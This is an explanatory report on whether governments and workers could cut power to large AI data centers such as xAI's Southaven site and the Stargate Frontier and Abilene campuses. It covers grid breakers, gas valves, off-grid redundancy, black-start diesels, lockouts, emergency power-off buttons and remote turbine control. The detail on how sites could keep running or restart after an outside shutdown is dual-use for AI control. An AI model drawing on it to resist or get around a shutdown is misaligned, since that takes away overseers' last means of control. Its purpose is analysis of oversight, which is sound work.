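In late July, xAI agreed with the Mississippi regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027 and said it was doing so rapidly (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). This is the strongest evidence that outside pressure has taken any turbine out of service, but it isn't conclusive. xAI had installed the first of them in August 2025, so the state's 12-month exemption was about to run out, and the company also had a permit for their replacements. The lawsuit may have sped up the agreement, but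 xAI would have needed some arrangement with the state even without it.

According to SELC (2026), the EPA confirmed in January that turbines like xAI's need construction and air permits. The agency has apparently not enforced that requirement in Southaven, and by June the Justice Department was trying to end the one lawsuit that sought to apply it.

That lawsuit relies on a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private groups sue polluters. The NAACP sent the required notice on February 13, 2026, and sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court in Mississippi on April 14. It asked the court to declare the plant unlawful, stop the violations, require pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

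On May 6 the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the unpermitted turbines while the case continued. They argued that machines weighing 200,000 pounds and measuring more than 100 feet could hardly be "mobile", according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). xAI kept adding turbines. The complaint had listed at least 27. By mid-May there were 57, according to court filings cited in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*, and in July 69 were running.

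The Justice Department asked on June 15 to join the case and dismiss it, citing national security and the government's authority over enforcement. xAI told a federal appeals court that the military relies on its AI model Grok for targeting (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). The appeals court refused to pause the case. On October 19 the trial judge, Debra Brown, let the government take part but ruled that it could not end the suit on its own (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it did have that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

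On October 30 Judge Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the suit. She ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air quality plan, and that the court did not have to accept the state regulator's view that they were. The ruling removes much of xAI's legal basis for running them. But the judge has not decided whether the company broke the law, and the request for an injunction appears to still be pending, seven months after the plaintiffs made it.

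If she grants it, xAI's own staff would have to switch the turbines off, and the company could be held in contempt if they refused. Ben Grillot, an SELC lawyer, told the Mississippi Free Press that the order would keep the turbines off until they had proper permits. The order would not cover the computers, but in May, when the grid supplied so little power, stopping the turbines would probably have shut down most of Colossus 2. If Musk's figure for the TVA connection is right, xAI could now move much of that load to the grid and comply without switching off many servers.

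Fines alone are unlikely to stop the plant either. If the court counted each of the original 27 turbines as one violation a day, the maximum penalty would be about $3.4 million a day. Those turbines have a capacity of 495 MW, which could bring in around $14 million to $16 million a day by Thomas's estimate of what AI data centers earn. The court could count more than one violation per turbine or impose far less than the maximum, but in most of these cases xAI would have had a financial reason to keep running the turbines.

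Residents have also filed a proposed class action over the noise, which they say has lowered their home values, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, and there is no indication that the suit has stopped any turbines.

### What xAI and the residents argue

xAI's best argument is speed. Thomas estimates that the same data center, built in Virginia with an ordinary grid connection, would have come online in 2031. An air permit for on-site generation can take a year or more even in the fastest states, so a company that waited for one would have lost much of the time it saved by not waiting for the utility. Other developers noticed, and Thomas thinks that Colossus may have been a main reason why so many of them began planning their own power plants in 2025.

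The company also argues that it followed its regulator's guidance. Judge Brown accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of the exemption. That did not get the case dismissed, but it might help the company reduce any penalty. xAI has said its temporary units comply with all applicable laws, according to Particle.news' *NAACP Sues Musk’s xAI Over Alleged Unpermitted Turbines at Mississippi Data Center*.

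xAI's defenders can also cite the permanent plant, which has a permit and should be cleaner than the trailers. The federal rule of January 2026 limits nitrogen oxides from new large turbines that run around the clock to 5 parts per million, which in practice requires a catalyst in the exhaust. xAI is also to build the transmission lines and transformers for its grid connection itself and pay a data center rate about 10% higher than before.

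Residents object that the plant started running before it went through public review. The temporary turbines had been operating for months when the Permit Board voted in March, and a permit for new machines doesn't address the pollution people had already breathed. SELC estimates that the turbines could also emit 25 tons a year of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. In Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*, a resident named Tipton asks for strict guidelines that are "followed to the T".

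The later permit is a good response to people who want no gas plant in Southaven at all, but a poor one to the complaint about 2025 and early 2026, when xAI relied on trailer-mounted turbines and a 12-month promise instead of pollution controls and a public hearing. The same sequence may repeat, because Musk announced two more data centers for Southaven in the autumn (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

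### Musk's proposal to cut the power

In 2023, before xAI had built either campus, Musk told Tucker Carlson on Fox News that the most powerful AI would run in a limited number of server centers, and that it might be wise for governments to have a contingency plan for shutting off the power to those centers. "You can just cut the power," he said, according to the transcript in The Daily Wire's *Musk: Governments Need To Have Plan To Cut Power*. He was describing a case in which people lost control of an AI and the administrator passwords stopped working. He also mentioned cutting the network connection.

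About a year later, xAI began trucking in generators. By mid-2026, a government that disconnected both campuses from the grid would have cut less than 160 MW and left 1,498 MW of turbines running. To shut the campuses down, it would also have had to cut off the gas, and they would still have had several hours of battery power and whatever diesel was in the tanks.

xAI's turbines have made the plan Musk proposed much harder to carry out, and neither xAI nor TVA has announced an off switch the government could use. Musk did not say that AI companies should depend on the grid, however, and xAI's need to get power quickly is enough to explain the turbines, even if it had no wish to avoid a shutdown.

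The new TVA connection lets the federally owned utility cut off what may be close to a gigawatt of supply by opening a breaker. If the company removes its temporary turbines before enough of the permanent ones are running, TVA could for a while cut most of the power at Colossus 2. Once the 41 turbines are finished, the gas plant could carry most or all of the load even if TVA opened the breaker.

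## A campus with no grid connection in Shackelford County, Texas

Vantage Data Centers is building a campus called Frontier near Abilene, Texas, that will generate all its own electricity from natural gas. The campus is part of Stargate, a program in which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank are building very large AI data centers. Because the campus will have no grid connection, neither a utility nor ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, will be able to cut its power by opening a breaker, and the main supply an outsider could cut is the gas.

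### Who owns it, and whether it has started

Holbrook and colleagues describe Frontier as 1.4 GW of computing power supplied by more than five hundred gas engines of 4.25 MW each. The state permit allows more engines than that. Texas authorized 620, with a combined capacity of 2,582 MW, on November 19, 2026, according to *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026). An earlier permit covered 210 engines and 709 MW.

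The lower count may reflect what the power company VoltaGrid has ordered. Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier*, a profile of the project, reports that VoltaGrid ordered 92 "power racks" of 25 MW each from the engine maker INNIO. At six 4.25 MW engines per rack, that would be 552 engines. But the order is for Oracle's data centers across Texas, so some of the engines may go to other sites.

Five companies each control a different part of the operation:

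| Company | Role at Frontier | What its staff could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Transfer | Supplies the gas | The fuel |
| VoltaGrid | Builds and operates the power plant | The engines |
| Vantage | Develops and operates the data center | Power to the buildings |
| Oracle | Owns the AI chips | The servers |
| OpenAI | Uses the chips | Its own models and training runs |

The information on who owns the chips comes from *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, a page in the research group Epoch AI's database of large data centers. Baxtel's *OpenAI Stargate*, a trade directory entry, lists the first building as leased from Vantage. VoltaGrid probably owns the engines, since it usually sells electricity rather than equipment, though a lender or leasing company could hold the title.

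Unlike in Southaven, a government could order a company that does not own the computers, VoltaGrid, to shut down the generators. VoltaGrid wants to keep the computers on mainly because of its contract, which probably guarantees uptime. It would therefore want to be sure the order was lawful before it stopped the engines and exposed itself to a claim.

Frontier had probably not started operating by early December 2026. Holbrook and colleagues wrote in September that operations would begin "imminently", and Oracle (2025) planned to deliver the first building in the second half of 2026. But in late November Thomas described the campus as still under construction and mentioned no operating buildings. Epoch AI found no computers running in July and expects the first building to be fully operational in August 2027 and the tenth in November 2028. It takes construction dates from state records and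 adds six months for installation and testing, so part of the first building could start earlier. Cleanview estimates first power between late 2026 and mid-2027, based on the pace of construction at the nearby Abilene campus.

The later buildings are much further off. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) lists one of them as starting construction on November 13, 2026, and finishing in April 2028.

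Satellite images of Frontier from April 2026 showed no generating equipment. Energy Transfer announced that it began delivering gas to an Oracle data center "near Abilene" in January 2026, but it was probably describing the older Stargate campus, about 20 km from Frontier.

Vantage has no public plans to connect Frontier to the grid, according to Cleanview. This is unusual, because most developers of off-grid sites want to keep the option of connecting later, according to Enlit World's *Why AI Data Centres Are Turning to Off-Grid Gas Solutions* (2026). Vantage could still decide to connect the site.

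### What the site must supply for itself

On any alternating-current system, generators have to produce as much power as the load uses at each moment. If they produce too much, they speed up and the frequency rises above 60 hertz, and if they produce too little, they slow down and it falls. A controller on each engine, called the governor, corrects this by changing the fuel flow. This takes time, and in the meantime only the energy in the spinning machines limits the change in frequency.

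The frequency's initial rate of change, in hertz per second, is 60 times the imbalance in megawatts, divided by twice the energy stored in the spinning machines in megawatt-seconds. If an island's machines store 2,000 megawatt-seconds and 100 MW of computers suddenly stop, the frequency begins to rise at 1.5 hertz per second (60 × 100 ÷ 4,000). Generators usually disconnect to protect themselves if the frequency moves a few hertz from normal, so the governors have a second or two to respond. In Virginia in 2024, the loss of 1,500 MW of demand raised the frequency by only 0.047 hertz, because generators across the eastern half of the continent shared the imbalance.

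ABB is supplying VoltaGrid with 27 synchronous condensers, large machines that spin in step with the generators but burn no fuel. Each has a flywheel attached to add spinning mass. The condensers slow changes in frequency, help hold the voltage steady and add to the fault current that the gas engines supply. ABB does not say which VoltaGrid sites will get them.

The flywheels may also be VoltaGrid's answer to the rapid load swings that xAI handled with Tesla batteries. Power Magazine's *Oracle Taps VoltaGrid for 2.3-GW Modular Gas Fleet* quotes the company promising "zero reliance on battery storage". By contrast, the chief financial officer of Liberty Energy, another supplier, said in July that batteries average half the gas capacity across its data center clients, according to Holbrook and colleagues. The choice matters for an outside shutdown because a flywheel stores only enough energy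 for seconds, whereas xAI's batteries could run much of its campus for hours.

A site with no grid connection must also be able to restart on its own after a complete outage, which engineers call a black start. A grid-connected plant can draw power from the grid to run its pumps, fans and controls while the first generator starts. Frontier's permit filing lists 20 diesel engines to power that equipment until the first gas engines are running. Those gas engines would then energize the site's circuits. Operators would match each additional engine to the frequency of the others before connecting it, and would turn on the computers in stages to avoid overloading the running engines.

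Frontier's operators could therefore restore power without a utility's help. A shutdown imposed from outside would last only as long as the gas stayed off or the companies obeyed an order.

### Why no single engine matters

Frontier's 1,400 MW covers only the computers. Adding 20% for cooling and other equipment gives 1,680 MW, so the 620 permitted engines would leave about 900 MW spare, or roughly a third of their total capacity.

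The spare engines make up for the missing grid. According to Enlit World, an individual thermal generating unit is about 90% reliable, while data center operators traditionally want 99.999%, or about five minutes of outage a year. If each engine at Frontier is available 90% of the time, an average of 558 would be running or ready to run, and the site would need about 404 of average size. If the engines fail independently, the number available would typically vary by only seven or eight, so a shortage would almost never happen.

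A plant with only six large turbines of 400 MW each would have nearly the same total capacity, but the site would need five of them running. If each turbine were 90% reliable, fewer than five would be available about 11% of the time.

The calculation overstates how dependable the plant would be because it assumes that engines fail independently. Real engines share a fuel supply, and bad weather or a software error can affect many of them at once. The calculation still shows why the plant could lose one engine, or even several dozen, without any computers turning off.

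Engines will also stop routinely for maintenance. Holbrook and colleagues write that a Jenbacher engine, the type at Frontier, may need major work after 60,000 or 80,000 running hours. If each engine ran 8,000 hours a year and needed an overhaul every 60,000 hours, VoltaGrid would overhaul about 83 of the 620 engines each year, or three every two weeks, while the others kept the site running.

A shutdown order would have to cover the whole plant to work, because if it named only particular engines, the operators could start others. The permit filing divides the engines into ten power blocks averaging 62 engines and 258 MW, so an order could also require shutting down only some blocks, though Vantage might then move the remaining power to the buildings it most wanted to keep running.

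### How much gas the site would burn

Energy Transfer has contracted to supply Nexus Hubbard, another Texas campus, with 150 million cubic feet of gas a day. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that this is enough for about 750 MW of engines. At the same rate, Frontier's 1,680 MW would use 336 million cubic feet a day.

The rate is realistic. A cubic foot of pipeline gas contains about 1,037 British thermal units (Btu) of heat, so the Nexus Hubbard engines would turn roughly 39% of it into electricity, which is normal for large gas engines. The 20% allowance for cooling is less certain, and with a 30% allowance Frontier would need 364 million cubic feet of gas.

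Another Energy Transfer contract implies a much higher figure, but it's probably an overestimate of Frontier's gas use. The contract provides up to 450 billion Btu a day for about 1.2 GW at CloudBurst's campus near San Marcos, according to World Pipelines' *Energy Transfer and CloudBurst sign agreement for natural gas supply*. That is a maximum, and CloudBurst probably reserved more than it expects to burn. At the same ratio, Frontier would need about 600 million cubic feet a day, and its generators would be converting only 22% of the heat into electricity, which is too low for a modern plant running steadily.

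Energy Transfer is to supply about 900 million cubic feet of gas a day to three Oracle data centers, two of them in Texas. That much gas would run about 4,500 MW of engines, more than enough to cover Frontier's estimated share.

Storing one day's supply on site would take about 4 million gallons of liquefied natural gas, since each gallon expands to roughly 83 cubic feet of gas. A road tanker carries about 10,000 gallons, so trucking in a day's supply would take about 400 deliveries, or one every three and a half minutes. Running only 10 MW of computers and cooling would take two or three tankers a day, about as many as diesel generators would need.

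Holbrook and colleagues list stored liquefied gas as one way a site can survive a pipeline failure, along with a second pipeline or engines that can burn another fuel. But neither Oracle's fact sheet nor Cleanview's profile mentions gas storage at Frontier, and storing a full day's supply would take a large industrial facility. Smaller tanks are more plausible, perhaps holding enough to run part of the site or allow an orderly shutdown.

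The large gas reserves belong to the pipeline company, Energy Transfer. Argus Media's *Energy Transfer to supply gas for Oracle AI* (2025) reports that the company is expanding its storage from 233 billion to 240 billion cubic feet, partly to serve data centers when cold weather freezes gas wells. If nobody else used it, 240 billion cubic feet would run Frontier for almost two years. The stored gas protects the site against a shortage at the wells, but it wouldn't help if Energy Transfer closed the valve between its pipelines and the campus.

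If the gas supply were cut off, the engines would run briefly on gas already in the pipe. A mile of 24-inch pipe at 800 pounds per square inch holds about a million cubic feet of gas, or roughly four minutes' supply for a site this size. A site with no other fuel would then run on UPS batteries for a few more minutes.

The black-start diesels could together supply at most about 30 MW, and only if Vantage could connect them to the computers. Vantage may also install backup diesels under a separate permit, but INNIO's order covers engines for both main and backup power, which suggests that gas engines will provide both. If so, closing the gas valve could shut down a site like Frontier within about an hour. An ordinary data center with two days of diesel would keep running much longer after the utility opened its breaker.

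### Who may lawfully stop the gas

Energy Transfer controls the valve, but its contract limits when the company may close it. Holbrook and colleagues explain that a firm gas contract sets the maximum daily quantity and the delivery points, while a cheaper interruptible contract lets the pipeline company cut deliveries when capacity is tight. Oracle has firm supply, according to Power Magazine. The full terms are private, and one of Energy Transfer's chief executives told analysts that its big technology customers are "very confidential".

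US gas contracts usually let the seller suspend deliveries if the buyer fails to pay or if an event beyond the seller's control prevents delivery. Under the gas industry's standard contract, those events include a binding court order or government rule. A warning that an AI model had become dangerous would not normally be enough. If Energy Transfer closed the valve at an official's informal request, Oracle could sue for breach of contract, so Energy Transfer would have good reason to ask for a written order first.

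The Texas Railroad Commission regulates the state's oil and gas industry, including pipelines that operate within Texas. It can act against a pipeline that breaks its safety rules. It also decides who gets gas first in a shortage, under a rule it adopted in 2022, the year after a winter storm left millions of Texans without power. Homes, hospitals and other essential users come first. Power plants registered with the grid operator appear to come next, so an off-grid plant could rank below them and lawfully lose its gas in a severe freeze. The commission's authority to do either doesn't depend on what the customer's computers are doing.

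**The federal pipeline safety agency**, part of the Department of Transportation, can order a company to suspend or restrict a pipeline whose operation "is or would be hazardous to life, property, or the environment". It can act before a hearing if delay would probably cause serious harm. Texas normally enforces the safety rules itself for pipelines within the state.

A court would probably reject the argument that supplying gas to a dangerous AI makes the pipeline's operation hazardous to life. Under the statute, the agency must consider the pipe's age and materials, what it carries, the area it crosses, and "other factors" the agency considers appropriate. The last phrase leaves some room for the argument, but the listed factors concern leaks and explosions, and a court would likely read "other factors" the same way. The president's emergency powers over natural gas are also a poor fit,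 because they require a severe shortage.

**A court** could consider a wider range of dangers, but someone would have to bring a case based on a recognized legal wrong. A state attorney general might sue over a public nuisance (an activity that unreasonably endangers the public) or a breach of the plant's permit. A prosecutor with evidence that someone was using the servers for a cyberattack would have a more familiar case than one who feared what a model might do next. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order within hours, but it would usually go to the companies running the site. A judge probably wouldn't order Energy Transfer to close its valve unless it was a party to the case or there was evidence that it was knowingly helping those companies disobey.

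None of these four routes was designed to deal with a dangerous AI, and only the court route seems likely to cover that case. OpenAI and Oracle can also shut down the servers voluntarily, without anyone cutting off the gas.

Officials have more power over a pipeline that has not been built. In July 2026, New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, another Oracle campus in the Stargate program, and Axios reported that this could contribute to a years-long delay. Developers need fewer such approvals in Texas. Holbrook and colleagues say that a pipeline within the state mainly needs the Railroad Commission's approval, though developers still need federal permits for water crossings and agreements with landowners.

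### What electricity regulators lose

Most of the authority that the state's Public Utility Commission and ERCOT have over a large data center comes from its use of the grid. They can set the terms for connecting it, and under SB6 ERCOT can disconnect it in an emergency. Frontier has no grid connection, so these powers don't reach it. The SB6 rules for data centers beside existing power plants don't apply either, because VoltaGrid's plant is new and was never registered as a stand-alone supplier to the grid.

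Texas law on who may sell electricity to customers might still affect VoltaGrid's contract with Oracle. But a dispute over that contract would be an indirect way to shut down a data center, and the utility commission would still have no way to cut the power directly.

An off-grid campus takes less away from the authority of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in Texas than it would elsewhere, because FERC already has no authority over electricity prices on most of the state's grid. Federal reliability standards apply to ERCOT, but they cover the interconnected grid, so they would not apply to a plant that never connects to it. NERC's upcoming standards for computing loads would have the same limit.

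A future energy secretary might claim authority over an off-grid plant under Section 202(c), the emergency authority the Energy Department used during the January 2026 storm, because the Texas order covered generators that never feed the grid. But Frontier already runs on its own engines, so ordering it to do so would change nothing, and its owners could not send power to the public without a transmission line.

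Air regulators keep their authority over the engines, as they do at xAI's plant in Southaven, but they may find it hard to withdraw a permit after granting it. Gina Hinojosa, who becomes governor of Texas on January 19, 2027, has promised to pause new data center permits. But on the day VoltaGrid received its permit in November, she said she could not stop projects that already had theirs, according to Thomas.

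Some states have exempted off-grid suppliers from utility regulation. A 2025 New Hampshire law lets a company sell electricity without being regulated as a public utility if its system stays separate from the grid. A Utah law from the same year lets private suppliers serve very large customers through their own closed systems.

In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a federal version, the DATA Act (Decentralized Access to Technology Alternatives). As introduced, it would create a category of supplier called a "consumer-regulated electric utility". These utilities would serve new customers through systems physically separate from the grid and would be exempt from federal electricity regulation. The bill went to the Senate's energy committee and does not appear to have passed either chamber. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027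 unless both chambers pass it first.

The exemption would make little immediate difference at Frontier, where federal electricity regulators already have almost no role. If it covers the whole Federal Power Act, it could also rule out the use of section 202(c). Its larger effect might be to keep some sites from connecting to the grid later, because a supplier would lose the exemption by connecting. No utility would ever have a breaker at those sites. State utility, pipeline and air pollution laws would still apply.

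### The dispute over leaving the grid

Supporters of off-grid power cite its speed and argue that households shouldn't have to pay for power lines and plants that one company needs. This is also the best argument for exempting off-grid suppliers from electricity regulation. Regulators set prices because a utility's customers usually can't go elsewhere, and they set reliability standards because one company's failure can black out its neighbors. Oracle chose its supplier, and a power failure at Frontier wouldn't spread to other customers.

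Latitude Media points out that a plant reserved for one data center cannot help other customers when the grid is short of power. Christian Okoye, who runs the risk analysis firm Occam Edge, told Axios that power engineers doubt off-grid data centers will meet their reliability targets. Some developers have already accepted lower targets. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects planned for 99% or 99.9% uptime while off-grid, which allows about 88 or nine hours of outage a year, respectively.

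Frontier's gas use could affect others more than its electricity use, because the site would draw from the same pipelines and storage that supply power plants and homes. In a winter shortage, the site's 336 million cubic feet a day could instead fuel about 1,700 MW of similar engines serving the public. The Railroad Commission can give other users priority when gas is short, but that power is for protecting the gas supply and doesn't give the commission general authority over the data center.

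## Abilene, Texas: who is on site at a campus and its power plant

The first campus in OpenAI's Stargate program, in Abilene, Texas, will probably have between 400 and 1,000 permanent workers once the builders leave. On an ordinary night, between 40 and 200 of them would be on site. They work for several companies, and most can switch off only part of the campus. Staff in other cities can often shut down servers, and sometimes turbines, over a network, but they usually work for the same companies as the people on site.

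### The companies and the power supplies

Lancium, an energy company, owns the land and developed the campus's two substations (200 MW and 1 GW), according to the city's economic development agency (Development Corporation of Abilene, 2025). Lancium leases part of the land to Crusoe, which built the data centers and the gas plant. Oracle owns the AI chips and OpenAI uses them. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, all eight buildings were probably running by November 1, 2026, with computers that can draw 824 MW.

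In December 2025 the Financial Times described a 361 MW plant with ten gas turbines, in a passage that a reader later posted under Thomas's February report. Crusoe finished the plant in January 2026, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. In July the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight reported that the site also had 62 diesel generators and that the developers wanted to add 41 turbines and 18 more diesel generators.

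Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* lists the planned turbines at 1,398 MW. Some of them may be for a separate campus next door, where Crusoe is building another 900 MW plant (Crusoe, 2026). OpenAI and Oracle were going to use that site, but Microsoft took it over, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*.

Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) says that the campus draws mainly on the Texas grid and that the turbines will ultimately be backup. The turbines' permits allow continuous use. Floodlight's thermal images from late March showed one of the ten turbines running, which could have been a test.

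The campus needs about 990 MW, with 20% allowed for cooling and other equipment. The ten turbines could supply a little over a third of that without the grid. The diesels would add less than 200 MW if each produces 3 MW, a typical size for a large data center generator. For now, losing the grid would force Crusoe to switch off a large part of the campus once any batteries ran down. The planned turbines could end the campus's dependence on the grid if enough of them serve these eight buildings.

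### Permanent jobs and construction jobs

Bloomberg News (2025) found in city documents that the Abilene project must create at least 57 full-time jobs, with an average wage of $57,600, in return for an 85% discount on city property taxes for two decades. Crusoe said at the time that it expected more than 100, including data center technicians, turbine plant operators and maintenance workers.

By May 2025, the project had grown to eight buildings, and the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025) estimated 400 direct jobs, or at least 50 per building. Oracle has since raised the estimate to 1,000 long-term jobs, according to Hunt, McAfee and Walden's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026). The higher figure may include contractors or later phases, but Oracle has not published a breakdown by employer.

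The construction workforce is far larger. Crusoe had more than 1,000 builders on site in January 2025 and more than 5,600 a day by August. Oracle gives a total of 9,000 construction jobs, which may count everyone hired over the life of the project. Many of these workers are still there, since work on the campus is not due to finish until 2027 and Microsoft's buildings are going up next door.

Meta's campus in El Paso has a similar ratio, with more than 4,000 builders at the peak and just over 300 permanent staff expected (Skinner, 2026, *How many jobs do data centers create?*). New Mexico is paying more than $3 million to support 95 hires at Oracle's Project Jupiter (D'Ammassa, 2026, *New Mexico puts $3M into Project Jupiter jobs in Santa Teresa*).

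Job promises are weak evidence of how many people a company will employ. Texas offers large data centers a sales tax break. In a ruling on one project, the Texas Comptroller (2023) cited a commitment to at least 40 jobs of at least 1,820 hours a year each. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by July 2026 the state had audited only 20 of the 138 data centers in the program, and that at least four of those 20 had not created the required jobs.

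### How many people are there at night

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post filled around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Oracle's *Data Center Technician 2* (2026), a job advertisement for Abilene, offers 13 days of vacation, 11 paid holidays and nine days of sick leave. A technician who used all of it would work 1,816 hours a year, which raises the number needed to 4.8. Allowing for training, five is a reasonable figure, so 100 shift workers means about 20 on site at any moment.

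Oracle's technicians work shifts of 10 to 12 hours, including nights and holidays. Crusoe's turbine operators also work shifts, while managers, planners and warehouse staff mostly work days. When Oracle began hiring for Abilene, it advertised at least 35 technician jobs, several more for night technicians, and positions for three site leads and a physical security manager, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics.

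The table shows how many people would be on site at night for each job total, first if everyone rotates through the shifts and then if only half do.

| Permanent jobs | Who gave the figure | At night, if all rotate | At night, if half rotate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | City tax agreement (minimum) | 11 | 6 |
| 100 | Crusoe, January 2025 | 20 | 10 |
| 400 | Development corporation, May 2025 | 80 | 40 |
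| 1,000 | Oracle, August 2026 | 200 | 100 |

The last column is probably more accurate. With 400 jobs, about 40 people would be on site at night, spread over eight buildings and a power plant, and a little over 200 on a weekday afternoon. Guards and cleaners often work for contractors, so the totals may not include all of them.

### Whether automation is reducing the staff

There is little sign of it in the job numbers. The job estimates for Abilene rose between January 2025 and August 2026, mostly because the campus grew. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Skinner that new data centers provide many more jobs than older ones did because they are much larger.

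Automation could still be reducing the number of workers per megawatt, but the two job estimates for the Abilene campus differ too much to show a trend. Each building has about 103 MW of computers, so the development corporation's figure works out to roughly one job for every 2 MW, and Oracle's to more than one per megawatt.

The work that remains is largely physical. Oracle's technicians install and replace servers, run cables, lift up to 50 pounds and climb nine-foot ladders. Oracle also expects them to use automated tools to find problems, so software now does some of the monitoring, but people still do the repairs. Robots have started to do simpler physical jobs, such as moving servers, which is much easier than replacing a cable in a crowded rack. The South Korean internet company Naver uses robots to store and carry servers at its data center in Sejong.

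The clearest reductions in on-site labor so far are in construction. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that building the mechanical and electrical systems in a factory cuts on-site labor by about 63%. They also report that the supplier Enchanted Rock uses small engines derived from truck engines, which are simpler to install and maintain than turbines. That could reduce the permanent crew at a power plant, but they give no staffing figures.

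### What each group can switch off

The division of work below is typical of a large campus. Crusoe and Oracle have not published a full staffing plan for Abilene, so some of the employers named are assumed.

| Group | Likely employer | What they can switch off | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server technicians | Oracle | Servers and racks | The rest of the hall |
| Electricians | Crusoe or a contractor | A building's breakers, UPS and backup generators | Other buildings |
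| Plant operators | Crusoe | The gas turbines | Whatever the grid, diesels and batteries can carry |
| Substation staff | Lancium or the utility | The grid supply | Whatever the turbines, diesels and batteries can carry |
| Guards | A security contractor | Usually nothing except emergency controls | Almost everything |

Shutting down a gas plant is an ordinary part of its operators' job. *Power Plant Technician/Control Room Operator*, an advertisement for a job at a plant in Blackstone, Massachusetts, lists shutdown and start-up among the operator's duties. Crusoe's *Control Room Operator* describes a similar job in Abilene, where one senior person coordinates the shift and operates the equipment through a computer system, including during cold starts and emergencies. Crusoe's *Turbine/Station Operator* describes the colleagues who walk around the plant, inspect the machines and look after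 the black-start generators.

None of these groups could easily shut down the whole campus alone, because other power sources would take over some or all of the load. To shut it down completely, the groups would have to work together, and the electricians would have to stop the backup generators from starting automatically.

The workers already use locks to keep equipment off. Before anyone repairs a dangerous machine, staff isolate it from its energy supply and attach a lock and a warning tag, and normally only the person who attached the lock may remove it. Crusoe's control room operators issue these lockouts. A shutdown order could require similar locks on breakers and fuel valves, but lockouts are usually meant to protect workers, and a company determined to restart could cut the locks off.

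### Emergency power off

In a common design, pressing an emergency power-off button energizes a small coil in each breaker that feeds the computer room, and the coil releases the mechanism holding the breaker closed.

Whether a US data center must have a shutoff control depends largely on which wiring rules its designer chose to follow. Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, a model code that most states adopt in some form, relaxes certain wiring rules for computer rooms, such as those for cables under a raised floor. In exchange, the room must have controls that disconnect its computer equipment and its dedicated cooling and ventilation, and firefighters and authorized staff must be able to reach those controls. A designer who follows the ordinary wiring rules can leave the controls out, unless a local official or another rule requires them.

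Article 645 also lets an operator go without the shutoff button if its systems must run continuously, for reasons that include business continuity. Many commercial data centers could qualify. The operator must have fire detection and suppression, an approved procedure for cutting the power and airflow, and qualified people available at all hours to meet firefighters and explain how to disconnect the equipment.

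Operators avoid the buttons because people press them by accident. A visitor who mistakes one for a door release can turn off an entire room, and a fault in the control wiring can do the same. A plastic cover prevents some accidental presses but not wiring faults.

Each emergency power-off button normally covers one room or zone. A state filing cited by Epoch AI describes four data halls in one of the Abilene buildings. If all eight buildings have the same layout, the campus has 32 halls averaging about 26 MW of computers each, and turning off one hall would leave 31 running. Crusoe's public description of the campus does not mention such buttons or other emergency power-off controls.

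The equipment outside the room also stays on. Article 645 requires the control to disconnect UPS batteries in the room from the computers, but the batteries stay charged. Turbines keep supplying other halls, and a backup generator can keep running with nothing to power. Large generators generally have their own emergency stop controls, and stopping an engine that way doesn't affect the grid supply. After the emergency, staff can reset the breakers and restart the servers.

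### Why a gas plant keeps people on site

No federal law sets a minimum crew for an ordinary gas plant, whereas a nuclear reactor must have licensed operators on duty. Some states and cities require a licensed operator for large boilers, which can affect gas plants that use their exhaust heat to make steam. Global Energy Monitor lists the Abilene plant as plain gas turbines, with no steam stage. (Crusoe's control room advertisement does include steam chemistry, perhaps because the company adapted a standard job description.)

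Contracts and practical needs matter more. Holbrook and colleagues write that a permanent off-grid plant needs people to operate it daily and respond to faults locally, as well as remote monitoring. A supplier that guarantees uptime cannot wait for a mechanic to fly in. At Abilene, operators also take deliveries of diesel and of the ammonia that the exhaust catalysts use to remove nitrogen oxides.

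Some gas plants run without permanent staff. Southern California Edison designed its McGrath plant in Oxnard, California, for remote operation with no permanent crew. The plant has a single turbine of about 45 MW that runs mainly when demand is high. Bloom Energy's fuel cells, which usually run on natural gas, often sit beside customers' buildings with no operator stationed there. Bloom monitors them from its own control center and can shut them down from there.

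Crusoe could probably run its turbines with fewer people, but it would save little. It advertised the control room job at $50 to $58 an hour, so staffing one post around the clock costs about $440,000 to $510,000 a year in wages. Thomas's estimate of what AI data centers earn implies that 824 MW of computers brings in roughly $1 million an hour. An on-site operator who prevents half an hour of lost computing a year would therefore save enough to cover roughly the whole year's wages for the post.

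### What people can do from elsewhere

Servers are the easiest part of a campus to turn off remotely. Each one typically has a small management processor that stays on when the main processors are off, so an administrator in another city can shut the machine down or restart it. OpenAI can also stop its own programs while leaving Oracle's servers running.

Turbines can work the same way if the owner chooses. The computers in a plant's control room send commands over a network, and a control room elsewhere can send the same commands if it has a connection and permission. A stop command closes the fuel valves, much as the turbine's automatic protection does when it detects a serious fault. Restarting after a fault is harder remotely, because someone may have to inspect the machine and reset a protective relay by hand.

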